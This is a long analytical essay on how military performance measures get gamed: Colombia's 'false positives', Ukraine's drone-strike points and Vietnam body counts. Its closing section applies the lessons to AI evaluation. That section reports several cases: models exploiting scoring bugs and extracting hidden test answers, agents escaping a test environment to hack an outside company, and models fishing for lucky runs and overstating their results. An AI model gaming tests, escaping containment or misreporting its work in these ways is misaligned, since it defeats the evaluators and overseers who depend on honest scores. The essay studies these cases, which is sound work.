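They also warn that their estimates "do not correspond to causal effects", because something else that changed over time might explain the pattern. They checked for earlier trends and found that in 2002, before the rewards, municipalities with more colonels or weaker courts showed no significant difference in how their false positives were changing. The differences also disappeared in 2009, although colonels led more brigades than ever. If colonels had simply been worse at controlling their troops, the differences should have remained. But there were so few false positives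 anywhere by then that differences would have been hard to detect. The army had also just dismissed senior officers, so the study cannot separate the effect of ending the rewards from the effect of fear of punishment.

The result for courts is more robust than the result for colonels. When the study allows each municipality its own trend, the estimate for courts hardly changes, but the estimate for colonels drops to 0.023 and is no longer statistically significant in the main version. Colonels led less than 1 percent of brigades in 2003 and 2004, so the evidence about them comes almost entirely from 2005 onwards.

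The study found that courts got worse in municipalities where colonels led more brigades. The share of complaints that concerned judicial officials rose there by about 1.5 percentage points, from an average of 7 percent. Officers who profit from weak courts have a reason to weaken them further, and there were cases of officers corrupting or obstructing investigators. This result needs more caution because the same municipalities already differed in 2002, though that difference disappears when the study removes extreme cases. The study also found no measurable fall in guerrilla or paramilitary attacks where colonels led more brigades, and the government's own attacks on armed groups became less common there.

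### From secret cables to dismissals

American diplomats reported false kills long before Uribe took office. The National Security Archive's *Colombia's "False Positives" Scandal, Declassified* (2009) describes a 1990 cable in which the US ambassador disputed the army's claim to have killed nine guerrillas. A military judge had apparently noticed that the dead men's uniforms had no bullet holes to match their wounds. In 1994 the embassy reported "body count mentalities" among officers seeking promotion. In 1997 a Colombian colonel told the Americans about a "body count syndrome" in which soldiers violated human rights to fill a quota and impress their superiors. In February 2000 an army brigade and an illegal paramilitary group each claimed to have killed the same two men, who had both left the guerrillas long before.

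The later rewards therefore greatly expanded an existing practice. But the cables were secret at the time, and the archive published most of them only in January 2009. The United States, whose officials wrote the cables, had meanwhile agreed to give Colombia billions of dollars in aid to fight guerrillas and drug cartels.

In 2006 at least two Colombian human rights groups published reports accusing the army of killing civilians this way for years. The government denied it, and one of the writers recalls that officials dismissed them as left-wing extremists. The magazine *Cambio* was using the term "false positives" by September 2007.

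The official totals should also have raised suspicion. According to figures cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, the government reported killing, capturing or demobilising more than 50,000 guerrillas between 2002 and 2007, when there were thought to be about 15,000. Recruits must have replaced some of the losses, but for the totals to be accurate, the guerrillas would have had to replace their entire force more than twice in six years.

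In July 2008 a soldier told the United Nations that his former unit had been killing civilians since at least 2005. He had deserted after discovering that the unit had killed his father and reported him as a guerrilla. The defence minister and the commander of the armed forces met him and ordered an internal investigation, which took a few weeks and found no evidence for his story.

On 25 September Clara López, a senior official in Bogotá's city government, announced that she had found 11 missing young men in a database of guerrillas killed in combat. The army had recorded their deaths within 48 hours of when they were last seen, too soon for the guerrillas to have recruited and trained them. Her cross-check worked because the army controlled the list of combat deaths but not what families reported to the city.

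The inspector general of the armed forces then led a second investigation, which in October confirmed the murders of the 11 men and Jaime Castillo and found cases in every army division. The first investigation had probably missed so much because it could treat the soldier's story as one man's word against his unit's, but by the autumn journalists had the victims' names and forensic teams had dug up their bodies. The army dismissed 27 officers according to the Pulitzer Center, or 30 according to the National Security Archive. Montoya resigned in November. The government also changed the 2005 directive and created a special unit of prosecutors for these killings.

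The army acted about three months after the soldier's complaint, but 14 years after the embassy's cable about body counts, and it kept the October report secret. The courts moved slowly. By 2019 the government counted at least 1,176 members of the security forces convicted over such deaths. El Espectador's *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias* (2026) reports that the peace tribunal's first sentence for false positives, against former members of the La Popa battalion, became final only in July 2026. In October the tribunal sentenced a former commander of the same battalion to six years and three months of detention for his responsibility as a superior. In November it sentenced five former soldiers to between five and a half and six and a half years of restorative work for 35 victims, according to Crónica del Quindio's *JEP condena a cinco exmilitares por falsos positivos en Antioquia*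 (2026).

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal named ten retired generals, including Montoya, among those most responsible for the spread of the killings between 2005 and 2008. It concluded that the army had an unwritten policy of treating combat kills as its main indicator of success. The tribunal asked seven of the generals to acknowledge responsibility. The other three, including Montoya, had already refused, so it sent their cases to its prosecutors. The three have yet to be tried. According to the tribunal, the posts in which the ten men contributed to the killings included some in the army's inspectorate. If that is right, at least one of them held a senior post in an office that should have been investigating the killings.

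Montoya denies ordering or knowing about any murders and blames lazy soldiers who wanted to cheat the army's system of rewards. That is a fair description of gaming, but it does not answer the charge that he created the pressure to produce kills. Some of the witnesses against him are convicted soldiers who might hope for shorter sentences, so their word alone is weak evidence. But soldiers' testimony led the tribunal to an undiscovered grave, where investigators found more than 70 bodies.

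### New targets in 2019

In January 2019 the army's new commander, General Nicacio Martínez, gathered his 50 top generals and colonels in a hangar outside Bogotá. Each found a form titled "Goal Setting 2019" for listing the previous year's total of surrenders, captures and deaths, and a goal for the new year. Officers said they were told to double their numbers. They soon received the same instruction in a written order. In February they were also ordered to launch operations with "60 to 70 percent credibility or exactitude". Officers said the previous standard had been at least 85 percent.

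Three senior officers described the orders to The New York Times, which published their accounts in *Colombia Army's New Kill Orders Send Chills Down Ranks* on 18 May 2019. Two of them had served during the earlier killings. They said that commanders were again offering extra leave for kills and that suspicious deaths had begun. Martínez admitted issuing the orders but said that he would accept a smaller increase from commanders who proposed one, and that the lower standard applied only to planning.

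On 21 May the army announced that it would modify its instructions, according to AFP's *Colombian army to reword controversial policy on kill orders* (2019). Three days later President Iván Duque said he was appointing an independent commission to review them. By 10 June the lower house of Congress was debating whether to censure the defence minister.

The public learned about the new targets about four months after the meeting in the hangar, and the army began to back down within three days. In the 2000s, nearly six years passed between the first rewards and the dismissals. The officers who objected in 2019, and the reporters and politicians who heard about the targets, already knew what such targets could lead to. The army was also still under investigation for the earlier killings, so an officer who followed the new orders had reason to fear a trial. But the officers who objected spoke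 anonymously because they feared reprisals from their superiors, so an officer with doubts still had no safe way to raise them inside the army. The reporter left Colombia the day after the story appeared, amid what he called false allegations from pro-government parties.

The 2019 target was also less dangerous in one respect, because it counted a capture or surrender as much as a death and so gave units no direct reason to prefer killing. However, Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained undated tables from one army division that ranked its units separately by kills, captures and number of confrontations. The tables appeared to be from around June, after the army had promised to change its instructions.

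## Ukraine's points for drone strikes confirmed on video

Since August 2024, Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme has rewarded drone units for killing Russian soldiers and destroying their equipment. A unit gets credit only after someone outside it has seen the strike on video, whereas in Colombia the soldiers who earned leave for a kill also supplied the body and the gun beside it. Units spend their points, known as ePoints, on drones and other equipment from an online store called Brave1 Market, where they had ordered over $2 billion of goods by November 2026, according to Mukhina (2026) in Euromaidan Press.

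These checks address a central weakness of the body count in Vietnam, where headquarters often had only a unit's own report of its kills. They are much less useful against a unit that makes real strikes on the wrong targets.

### From a strike to a new drone

A crew normally needs two recordings to claim a strike, as Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, explains. The process works like this:

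1. The attack drone films its approach, and the picture cuts out on impact.
2. A second drone, usually one used for surveillance, films the result.
3. The unit uploads the videos to DELTA, the software that Ukraine's armed forces use to manage the battlefield.
4. Analysts in Kyiv check the time stamps, decide whether the crew hit the target or destroyed it, and award points.
5. The unit picks equipment on Brave1 Market, and the government pays the manufacturer.

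Deliveries were slow at first. In June 2025 the commander of one drone company told Shevko that she had been waiting since January for drones her unit had earned. Mukhina reports that by November 2026 items in stock were arriving in about eight days.

### What each target earns

Ukraine now classifies the full list of point values, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). The latest examples come from Andrii Hrytseniuk, the director of Brave1, the government technology agency that runs the programme. He gave 12 points for a Russian casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one, as reported by Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*. A fuller list appeared in October 2025, when Barker (2025), in *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*, gave these values:

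| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | 8 |
| Soldier killed | 12 |
| Drone pilot wounded | 15 |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 70 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 |

A basic attack drone cost 1.3 points in June 2025, and a heavy bomber drone called a Vampire cost 43. At those prices, a unit that killed one soldier earned enough points to buy nine basic drones. Units can also earn points without attacking anyone, for example by sending a ground robot to deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded.

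The government changes the point values to steer crews towards particular targets. According to Barker, killing a Russian soldier earned 2 points at the start, 6 from October 2024 and 12 from May 2025. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, the government's account, dates the last increase to September 2025. Shevko wrote in June that the value was "up to 12", so 12 points may have applied only in some cases at first.

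In March 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence extended the points to snipers and some air-defence crews, and added a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems. In April it set the reward for killing a drone operator at twice the reward for killing an infantryman, although Barker had reported roughly that ratio six months earlier. On 4 December it announced that short-range air-defence units would earn five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered attack drone as for hitting an ordinary piston-engine one (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

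Crews seem to respond to these changes. Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped devise the programme as digital minister and is now defence minister, said that kills doubled within a month after the reward for infantry rose from 2 points to 6, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of a *Politico* article. The checks make it unlikely that crews invented the extra kills. But a bigger reward gives crews more reason to film and upload kills they would have made anyway, and Russia was sending more men forward on foot in small groups, which could also have raised the count.

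### What the videos can rule out

Schwarzkopf could invent a body count over the radio when his superiors in Vietnam wanted one, but a Ukrainian crew that wanted to invent a kill would need footage from two drones with matching time stamps and would have to get it past an analyst who watches such footage all day. The soldiers who spoke to Barker, to Shevko and to the BBC for *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* had many complaints about the programme, but none accused another unit of making up a strike.

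The requirement for video also leaves out real results. The attack drone's picture may fail just before impact, or the surveillance drone may be busy directing artillery. A soldier from one drone regiment told Shevko that his crews flew 10 or 15 kilometres behind the Russian front but got no credit for those missions, because they could not confirm what they had hit. In Vietnam, the deaths that nobody saw may have roughly offset the invented ones. Ukraine's checks leave little room for invented strikes but still miss the real ones that nobody filmed, so the credited total could be too low.

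Video is less reliable about what happened to the target. A soldier lying still may be dead or badly wounded. In September 2025 Digital State UA reported more than 18,000 enemy combatants "eliminated", while The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* reports officials as saying that 18,000 had been killed or wounded. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) points out that a "hit" on a vehicle means only that the drone struck it.

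In the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), a US Army law professor concludes that the programme appears lawful and that its videos could also serve as evidence in war-crimes cases. He warns, however, that rewards could affect how soldiers judge a doubtful situation. Under the values Barker reported, killing a soldier earned 4 points more than wounding him. This gave crews a small incentive to strike a wounded man again, even though the law forbids attacking someone too badly hurt to fight. If Hrytseniuk's 12 points for a casualty apply equally to wounded and dead, that incentive has gone. The 120 points for a prisoner give crews a strong incentive to capture soldiers instead.

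### Who does the checking?

The State Service for Special Communications used to verify strikes and hand over the drones. In 2025 Brave1 took over the verification and the calculation of points, according to hi-tech.ua's *Ukrainian military will be able to exchange hitting targets points for drones*. The analysts who check the claims are therefore outside the units that make them, which is a big improvement on a battalion counting its own kills, but they work for the agency that created the competition and runs the store.

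The agency's superiors also have reasons to like high totals. At an event in January 2026 to present the points system, Volodymyr Zelensky cited the nearly 820,000 targets that drones had struck the previous year and gave Ukraine's highest award to two drone commanders. The announcement by the President of Ukraine (2026) credited one with about 12,000 targets in nine months and the other with more than 30,000 since June. They may not have received the award for their totals, but other commanders could easily conclude that they did. The rewards are personal as well as collective, because some drone operators also receive cash for destroyed equipment, according to a battalion commander in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026).

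The analysts' workload has grown quickly. Averre reports that Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, or roughly 8,300 a day that month. Brave1 does not appear to have published how many claims it rejects or how often a second analyst reviews a decision. Those figures would be the simplest evidence of how strict the checks are. For example, a sharp fall in the rejection rate as claims increased would suggest that the analysts were rushing.

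### Disputed hits and disabled vehicles

Several units often fire at the same vehicle, and two videos can show that it was destroyed without settling who deserves the points. A drone commander with the call sign Stun told Barker that units had argued in group chats about who hit a target first. Time stamps can settle some of these disputes, but they are less helpful when one crew stops a vehicle and another finishes it off, or when artillery is also firing.

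A soldier who gave his name to the BBC as Dymytro made the most direct accusation of gaming. He complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked already disabled vehicles to earn points. His published comments don't include a specific case.

Striking a disabled tank is not always a waste, because the enemy may tow it away and repair it. The programme itself pays 20 points for stopping a tank and 40 for destroying one, so its designers evidently wanted some tanks hit twice. But the prices also make it tempting to hit a vehicle that nobody could repair. Suppose that a crew sends a basic drone costing 1.3 points at a wrecked tank and claims 20 points for damaging it. If there is no penalty for a rejected claim, the crew comes out ahead on average whenever the chance of fooling the analysts is above

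1.3 ÷ 20 = 6.5 percent, or about one in 15.

The analysts could catch many such claims by comparing the time and place of a strike with those of strikes in earlier videos, since units upload all their videos to the same system. They could also require footage of the vehicle moving or firing before the strike, though that would exclude some good targets. A crew with few drones would have better uses for one than hitting a wreck in the hope of earning points.

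### Chasing the points

In the programme's early months, strikes on tanks and rocket launchers earned far more points than strikes on infantry. Shevko writes that some crews chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry pushed dangerously close. All of those strikes could have been real and properly filmed. Drone commanders argued over the point values at monthly meetings led by Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, and one of these meetings led to the increase to 6 points for infantry.

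Hrytseniuk gives a different reason for the later doubling. He told the Post that Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and come to rely on small groups of infantry, which made the change necessary. Both explanations may be right, but only Shevko's involves gaming. In Shevko's account, the original values had drawn crews away from an immediate danger, while in Hrytseniuk's they had gone out of date.

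Changing the point values can create a new distortion. After the reward for infantry reached 12 points, Oleksandr Karpiuk, an army officer and drone pilot, complained that crews no longer had any incentive to hunt for the air-defence systems that shot down Ukraine's most expensive drones. Instead, he said, the system rewarded them for hitting "the guy on crutches shifting between trenches". He also thought that killing a drone operator earned far too few points. That reward later increased, though not necessarily because of his complaint.

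Shevko reports that some units, which he doesn't name, kept intelligence from their neighbours or left positions vulnerable by moving drones from quiet sectors to busy ones. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the drone unit Achilles and was one of the two officers Zelensky decorated, replied that a minority of selfish commanders were at fault, not the programme. The US Army's 1970 study defended statistics similarly, but it also blamed the Army for promoting the people who misused them. Fedorenko has benefited from the programme, since his unit is one of the highest-ranked. But he also gives an encouraging example, in which his unit and a National Guard brigade destroyed three vehicles together and each commander insisted that the other take the credit for a disputed one.

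Other soldiers say they sometimes ignored the points. A pilot called Red told Barker that another team had beaten his to an armoured vehicle, so his team burned the log raft it was towing, which the Russians could have used to cross a river. Rafts earned no points, which the team either knew already or soon learned. A user of the programme quoted by Low (2026) says it is imperfect but leads crews to pursue targets that matter more to the general staff, when they might otherwise hit whatever was available.

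Critics expect more gaming than anyone has documented. Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, applies Goodhart's law to the programme and warns that units may prefer targets worth many points even when they matter little, or send several drones after a target that others are already attacking, but he gives no cases. The published evidence of gaming consists mostly of Dymytro's complaint and an opinion piece by Shevko about unnamed units. Ukraine's government does not appear to have published any investigation or answered Dymytro's charge directly. Serving soldiers may be reluctant to accuse other units in wartime, so the scarcity of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

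The points can also mislead when nobody games them. A well-equipped unit in a busy sector earns more points, which it can spend on drones that earn it still more. One pilot compared the programme to football's Premier League, where a team without good equipment can never catch up. Petrov reports that two of the more than 400 participating units earned 18 percent of all the points awarded in a single month. They may well be the best units, but their scores partly reflect the equipment they already had. The effect was limited in mid-2025, when Shevko wrote that many units got only about 20 percent of their drones through the programme.

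### Attrition with better evidence

In January 2026 Zelensky said the "optimal level" of Russian losses was about 50,000 a month, enough to exceed the reinforcements Russia could send. MACV hoped to reach the same crossover point in Vietnam. Defence officials said drones had killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russians in April, and Fedorov said that for five months in a row Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise.

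Ukraine has much better evidence of enemy casualties than MACV had, but some of the same problems remain. Emil Kastehelmi, an analyst at the Black Bird Group in Finland, told the Post that the casualty reports do not separate the wounded from the dead, and that some of the wounded may return to the front. Strike videos also cannot show how many men Russia recruits. Another analyst, Franz-Stefan Gady, thought it reasonable to assume that Russia was losing more men than it recruited, but said that its forces were not shrinking significantly and that it would not run out of manpower.

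Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought that the losses were preventing Russia from building up reserves, but that killing infantry would not be enough to win. He thought Ukraine's most important task was to expand its strikes deeper behind the front, where crews find them hardest to film.

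## Who noticed, how long it took, and what followed

Ukraine raised its reward for killing infantry about two months into the points programme, after drone commanders argued with the commander-in-chief over the point values. The American military never dropped or corrected the body count in Vietnam.

The table compares the eight cases. Its dates are the earliest that the evidence supports, and people may well have known sooner. "Action" means the institution punished somebody, ordered units to stop or changed the measure to prevent gaming. The Osprey squadron represents readiness and compliance reports because its dates are the clearest.

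| Measure | Who gained | Ranks knew | First internal record | What triggered action | Time from knowledge to action | Did the measure or rewards change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy dead in Vietnam | Commanders seeking promotion | 1969–70 | November 1967 | Nothing | No action | No |
| Enemy dead in Speedy Express | The division's commanders | Early 1969 | June 1970, with hints in September 1969 | Nothing | No action | No |
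| Enemy strength in Vietnam | MACV's leaders | Early 1967 (analysts) | May 1967 | Nothing | No action | Yes, in a way that hid the problem |
| US Army reports on absences, readiness and inspections | Officers who needed a perfect record | Before May 1970 | June 1970 | The My Lai inquiry prompted a study | Unclear | The Army changed how it chose commanders, but not the figures |
| Osprey readiness | The squadron and the programme | December 2000, or about two years earlier by the mechanic's account | January 2001 | A letter and tape, with television interest | About a month, or two years | No sign of it |
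| Missile crew exam scores | Officers and their commanders | November 2011 | August 2013 | An unrelated drug inquiry | Just over two years | Yes |
| Enemy dead in Colombia | Soldiers and commanders | 1997 | October 2008 | A city official's list of missing men | 11 years | Yes, but numerical goals returned in 2019 |
| Drone-strike points in Ukraine | Drone units | By October 2024 | None published | Drone commanders' arguments | Two months at most | Yes, repeatedly |

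The first four cases come from one army within about four years, and Westmoreland was a senior figure in all of them, so they should not count as four independent pieces of evidence about how armies behave. The quick result in the Osprey case isn't typical of readiness reporting, since Wong and Gerras were still describing false training reports in 2015.

### Early knowledge, late action

People in the ranks usually knew first, because anyone who invents a report knows it is false. The enemy strength estimates are an exception, because headquarters imposed the low total and the people who knew about it were intelligence analysts and senior officers. Selective effort can also go unnoticed. A Ukrainian crew that hunted tanks while infantry advanced was doing what the points encouraged and may not have thought of it as gaming.

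Written findings generally came later. This was probably true of the body count too, even though the Pentagon's analysts warned of possible exaggeration in November 1967, before Schwarzkopf's second tour. The analysts presumably had earlier padding in mind, and their warning probably seems to come first because of which soldiers later told their stories.

Written findings did little by themselves. By mid-1970, senior officials had written accounts of some version of the problem in all four Vietnam-era cases, yet the Army kept counting bodies. In the later cases, the problem usually got attention only because of an accident, an outsider or somebody willing to report it.

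Some people did act without outside pressure. The Colombian general who investigated Brigade XI's high count was new to the brigade, just as Westmoreland was new to his command when MACV raised its estimate of enemy strength in 1964. In Ukraine, commanders could complain at a regular meeting, and changing a point value did not require anyone to admit to cheating. It would be more embarrassing to investigate the accusation that some crews attack disabled vehicles for points.

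A commander could also refuse to compete on body count. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division in Vietnam, said he didn't know his division's count and didn't much care, according to HistoryNet. His attitude may have spared his officers some pressure, but MACV kept using the measure for other units.

### How the channels compare

The Osprey mechanic's anonymous letter got a commander removed from his post within a week, while the Concerned Sergeant's anonymous letters had no effect. Unlike the mechanic, the sergeant had no tape, and his charges implicated a general whom the Army had recently promoted.

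Surveys are better than letters at showing how widespread a belief is. Nobody could dismiss the hundreds of officers surveyed in 1970 as one man with a grievance. But surveys rarely identify an offender or prove that a particular report is false, and none of the surveys in these cases led directly to a punishment. They also depend on a promise of anonymity that a court may later test, as Kinnard discovered. Jones writes that the Army rarely surveys the generals responsible for combat operations as a group, and suggests that a retired general who served in Iraq or Afghanistan might conduct such a survey now.

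Inspectors can demand records that a survey team never sees, but they need to know where to look, and their superiors may not publish what they find. Colombia's first internal investigation in 2008 found nothing, and the public waited 36 years for the US Army inspector general's estimate of civilian casualties in Speedy Express. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that inspectors' semiannual reports across the US government took 106 days to become public for the second half of fiscal 2025, compared with an earlier average of 53, and that inspectors were doing less work.

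Cross-checks were often the easiest way to detect gaming, because the second number already existed, as the count of captured weapons did in Speedy Express. The check fails if the people gaming the measure control both numbers, as Colombian soldiers with spare guns did. It also requires someone who is free to act on a discrepancy, which the CIA's analysts were not.

Courts were the slowest. Witnesses testified under oath about the political ceiling on estimates of enemy strength only in the 1980s, in Westmoreland's libel suit. In Colombia, the peace tribunal issued its first final sentences for false positives almost 18 years after the dismissals. The comparison of Colombian municipalities suggests that courts may do more good beforehand, by making soldiers expect an investigation.

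The press reported quickly when it had the facts and chose to print them, as *The New York Times* did with Colombia's 2019 targets, but *Newsweek* held the Speedy Express story for months. News of another scandal also helped expose the one at Charleston.

Action was most likely when a complaint came with evidence the unit could not easily explain away, such as a tape, text messages or a list of missing men. But the Army had both the sergeant's letters and the division's weapons figures and still did not investigate. It could still keep the letters secret in 1970 and 1971, whereas exposure had become hard to avoid by the time of the Osprey and Colombian cases.

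### The cases nobody found

Historians can study these cases only because somebody exposed them. A unit that pads its reports carefully, in an army that nobody investigates, leaves little evidence. These eight cases therefore cannot show how often armies game their measures, or what share of the gaming goes unnoticed.

They may also make the delays look too short. Suppose that 100 units begin gaming a measure in the same year, and that each year somebody exposes 10 percent of those still hidden. The true average time to exposure is ten years. A historian who looks after ten years will find about 65 of the units, with an average delay of

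10 − (10 × 0.9¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 4.6 years.

That average is too low because it leaves out the 35 units that will take longest. Late starting dates also lower it. For example, the table dates the cheating at Malmstrom from November 2011 only because the phone evidence begins then.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because historians write more about scandals than about routine corrections. Hardly anybody remembers that MACV corrected its figures for captured enemy. If armies often fix such problems quietly, the typical delay is shorter than the famous cases suggest. We cannot tell from exposed cases alone which bias is larger.

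Checking a sample of reports, chosen whether or not they look suspicious, is a better way to learn how common false ones are. Colombia's peace tribunal came close to this with its representative sample of reported combat deaths, though the sample covered only units on the Caribbean coast.

### Did the lesson last?

After Vietnam, American commanders were wary of announcing body counts. *America's Afghan Victims* (Type Investigations, 2013) quotes General Tommy Franks, who led the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, as saying, "We don't do body counts." But commanders still kept count of the people their forces killed or captured.

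Schroden (2026) writes in *What Have We Learned from the 9/11 Wars?* that the pace of the raids also became a goal. General Stanley McChrystal increased his counter-terrorism task force's raids and strikes from several a week to ten or more a night. One Navy SEAL said he had learned from McChrystal that "if you can't get quality, get quantity of missions". Schroden, who analysed the war for 13 years, writes that American forces killed thousands of Taliban commanders and perhaps 10,000 or more fighters, yet the group grew almost continuously.

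Published estimates of how often a raid or strike got its intended target range from 50 to 95 percent. At ten raids a night, that would mean between one miss every two nights and five misses a night. Schroden thinks the resulting harm to civilians undermined the wider campaign. He can't show how strong the Taliban would have been without the raids, and he accepts that the same methods greatly weakened al-Qaeda, which was far smaller and more hierarchical. He doesn't accuse anyone of inventing results. Like the South Vietnamese navy's boat searches in 1964, the raids really happened, but their number was a poor guide to who was winning. Schroden sees the same faith in strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, where the United States had hit well over 10,000 targets by August without reopening the Strait of Hormuz.

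The public does not know how the military is judging its campaign against suspected drug boats. Between September 2025 and early September 2026, American forces killed at least 221 people in 66 strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Task & Purpose reported in May 2026 that U.S. Southern Command, which runs the campaign, had told inspectors general it could not publicly release its measures of effectiveness. For the following quarter, the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026) counted at least 19 boats struck and 56 people killed, up from 12 boats and 40 people. The inspectors relied on public statements because the command said it could not give them a releasable count.

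The administration says U.S. boat strikes have cut drug trafficking by up to 98 percent, according to The Center Square. A Drug Enforcement Administration assessment described in The Washington Post's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026) found that the strikes had not reduced the amount of cocaine entering the United States. Both claims could be right if the 98 percent figure covers only small boats, since experts cited by the inspectors say traffickers have moved to land routes and container ships.

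Coast Guard drug seizures are hard to use as a cross-check because a fall could mean fewer drugs at sea or fewer ships looking for them. Seizures were 36 percent lower in the six months to March 2026 than a year earlier. The Coast Guard says it has not changed its operations, but it had about two cutters a day in the area in the spring of 2026, compared with five in August and September 2025.

None of this is evidence that anyone is gaming a measure. According to Columbia Gorge News, Southern Command says it uses internal metrics, and they may be good ones. Secrecy can protect a measure, as Askonas argued about the body count, but only if the officers whose careers depend on the measure don't know what it is. Southern Command is keeping its metrics from the public, but its own officers presumably know them.

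*The Assessment Gap in U.S. Counter-Terrorism Strikes* (Loucks, 2026) documents that official reporting on strikes in Africa has also shrunk. In January 2024 U.S. Africa Command announced how many militants a strike in Somalia had killed. By August 2026 its announcements gave only the date, the group and the distance from the nearest town. Its quarterly assessments of civilian harm stop at June 2025. The Soufan Center (2026) counts 126 American strikes in Somalia in 2025.

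The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, none of them on the boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Loucks argues that the Pentagon counted no civilian deaths on the boats because of how the government classified the people aboard. A member of Congress said defence officials had told her they did not need to identify everyone on a boat before striking it. Troops in Vietnam who counted every doubtful body as a guerrilla could also have reported very few civilian deaths.

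Loucks also gives the case for secrecy. Details of a strike can reveal intelligence methods, and if the government claims to have killed a man, a group can embarrass it by releasing a new recording of him. But he points out that Africa Command published casualty figures for years without disclosing which units and equipment were involved.

### Why armies keep counting

A captain can walk to the motor pool to see whether his trucks run, but a general with hundreds of units needs reports to decide which of them get spare parts. The 1970 US Army War College study traced much of the Army's reporting to this need to compare units and share out scarce resources. It also recommended that reforms not add to the statistical burden. Expert judgment is not obviously more reliable than numbers, since a Pentagon task force praised the nuclear force's discipline while missile officers were texting each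 other exam answers.

People also have to check the measurements. Loucks used to help oversee about $80 million a year of counter-terrorism aid in East Africa. The aid had outside evaluations and targets agreed in advance. Even so, inspectors found in 2020 that one employee in his bureau was responsible for 86 projects worth almost $147 million, too many to supervise properly.

Loucks also kept his own count of high-profile attacks in Mogadishu, the Somali capital. It rose from 10 in 2015 to 42 in 2017, when one truck bomb killed 587 people. Foreign donors, including his bureau, then paid for better vehicle checkpoints. In December 2019 the militant group al-Shabaab tried another truck bomb, but it exploded at a checkpoint on the edge of the city. Loucks was judging a programme he had helped to run, and other things may have contributed to the improvement. But neither he nor the checkpoint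 guards could have concealed a large bombing in the capital by leaving it out of a report. He concedes that al-Shabaab is arguably stronger outside the city than it was before.

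## What the military record suggests about AI systems that satisfy their evaluators

The checkpoint outside Mogadishu could be judged by whether a bomb got through, but AI developers seldom have such a clear result. They usually score a trained AI system, or model, on tasks that a program can mark automatically. In reinforcement learning, they then adjust the model to make whatever behavior earned a high score more likely, even if that behavior was a trick.

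An AI system can learn to game its evaluation without anyone intending it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI used a scoring model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on their answers, and several models kept bringing up the subject. The US Army's 1970 study warned of a similar loop, in which officers promoted on the basis of false reports would set the standard for the next generation, although those officers knew their reports were false.

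### Stolen answers and lucky runs

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up of a task. The models could state that users would not want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked.

A year later METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard software. In one task the model included code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The missile officers at Malmstrom had also obtained answers in advance, but colleagues had sent them.

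Cheating made it hard to say how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70 percent if the evaluator accepts the cheating, 50 percent if each cheat counts as a failure, and 62.5 percent if the evaluator excludes the 20 tasks. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on choices like this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

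In the most alarming case, a group of OpenAI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company outside the test. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

A model can also mislead its evaluator without stealing anything. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new method for training AI. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips, then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method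 achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training down, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method has no effect and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the true average. The Air Force's letter to the Senate had a similar flaw because it gave each fighter's readiness in its best month.

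Fable 5's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion, but they conclude that a person would have to check everything such a model submits. That would remove much of the benefit of delegating the work.

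### Some models cheat far less than others

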